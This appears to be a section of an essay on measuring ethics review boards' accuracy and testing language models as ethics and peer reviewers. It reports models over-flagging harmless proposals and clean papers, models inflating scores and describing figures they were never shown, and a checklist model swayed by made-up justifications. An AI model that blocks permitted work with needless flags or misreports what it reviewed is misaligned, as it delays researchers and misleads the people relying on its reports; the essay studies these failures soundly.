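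At NeurIPS 2021, authors withdrew 29% of papers flagged for ethics concerns, compared with 20% of all submissions, and the conference accepted 16% of the flagged papers, compared with 25.6% overall. The same pattern would appear if reviewers flagged papers they disliked, even if the flags did no harm, so we can't conclude from these figures that ethics flags drive away good work.

When a board is evenly split on a project with small, reversible risks, it could, as an experiment, use a lottery to decide whether the project gets a limited pilot or waits. After a few dozen of these lotteries, the board would know how the projects it nearly refused tend to turn out. It would still know little about the ones it refused unanimously.

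### Language models as ethics reviewers

Language models could make some of these methods much less work. Suppose a model has the same error rates as the board in the example but makes its mistakes independently. If it reads all 865 approved projects, it will flag about eight of the 10 misses, along with about 86 good projects. Staff who check those 94 projects will find about eight misses, whereas a random sample of 100 contains about one. This gain depends on both of the model's error rates, and none of the tests of models on ethics review described here reports both.

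*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) reports the test that comes closest to measuring sensitivity. Grohmann, who heads the ethics committee of an Austrian research institution, built a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to review social science proposals. To test it, Grohmann had ChatGPT-4o write 25 fictional proposals, each around a specified ethical issue, and told it to hide the serious breaches as if to deceive a committee. One was an interview study in which patients would answer questions from the consultant in charge of their ward.

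EthicAlly found the intended issue in 24 of the 25 test proposals. Even if these proposals were typical, the true rate could be as low as 80%. A model wrote them, which may make them easier for another model to read than a researcher's own. Grohmann also chose the issues and judged the answers. The test had no separate set of acceptable proposals, so it gives no false-positive rate. That matters because Grohmann says the tool tends to be cautious with vulnerable groups.

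*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, a 2025 conference paper by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, compared models with people on one real proposal. The proposed study would collect videos in which children promote beauty products, and an IRB had already exempted it from full review. One ethicist raised five issues and another raised ten, with three in common. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed the proposal five times each, and all ten reports included those three issues. But every report listed between six and nine issues, and the researchers suspect this reflects the usual length of a model's answers more than the proposal. If so, a model might also list about eight issues for a harmless project.

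Tests of peer review, where models look for scientific errors, point to the same problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes clean copies of 15 machine-learning papers. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on them, almost nine per paper. A panel judged only 12 of these clearly false, so most were at least defensible. But if any flag could hold up a project, nearly all the clean papers might have been delayed. More structured instructions cut the false flags to nine, but the share of flags that were false rose from 9% to 13% because the total fell by almost half, to 69.

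Other models err in the opposite direction. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) found that the models it tested failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown.

Models also do narrower jobs, such as checking documents against a standard. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, three models answered 32 standard questions about the information sheets for six clinical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and took about seven minutes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* reports an average accuracy of about 80% for GPT-4.1 in working out what consent forms allow. A review body needs to know how many of the errors wrongly find permission, because those could expose patients' data, while wrongly finding no permission only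 delays research.

Newer models will probably do better on all of these tasks, but developers will also learn which answers the models approve. When NeurIPS tested a model that checked authors' answers to its submission checklist, made-up justifications could raise the scores, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024). Reviewers should therefore check a model's approvals against the system under review, as they would a person's.

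### Whether human verdicts are a fair standard

Comparing a model's verdicts with a board's past decisions measures how closely the model matches the board, including the board's mistakes. Suppose a perfect model reviews the 1,000 projects in the example and flags exactly the 50 bad ones. The board flagged 135 projects, and only 40 of those are among the model's 50. Scored against the board, the perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of 30%, while a model that copied every board decision, mistakes included, would score 100%.

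Human reviewers also disagree with each other. The two ethicists in Hey and colleagues' study raised only three of the same issues, and the researchers say there is no fully objective standard for a good ethics review. The English committees reached different decisions on the same trial, so a model that disagrees with one reviewer may agree with another.

Human reviewers are still a fair comparison for a model, as long as their verdicts aren't treated as the correct answers. A review body can give a board and a model the same planted and clean cases, then have judges score the results without knowing which reviewer produced them. For real projects, a panel can examine the system as well as the two reports whenever the board and the model disagree, and record its reasons. If the panel is divided over values, the case should count as disputed, not as an error by either one.

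### Figures a review body should publish

A short annual table would let outsiders judge most of this:

1. How many projects arrived, and how many the body passed, changed, delayed or refused.
2. How many planted bad cases the reviewers caught and how many planted good ones they flagged, by type of harm.
3. How many approvals new reviewers re-examined, how they chose them, and how many serious misses they found.
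4. How often two boards gave the same project different verdicts.
5. How many incidents involved approved projects, and in how many of these the reviewers lacked or misread a fact that would have changed their verdict.
6. How many refusals ended in an appeal or a later approval, and how long good projects waited.

The body should publish raw counts with any percentages, so that readers can see how uncertain the rates are. A supermarket chain that reviews 20 projects a year can't estimate its sensitivity from its own approvals. It could combine its counts over several years, or share a set of planted cases with other retailers. Someone outside the companies would write new cases each year so that nobody learns the answers.
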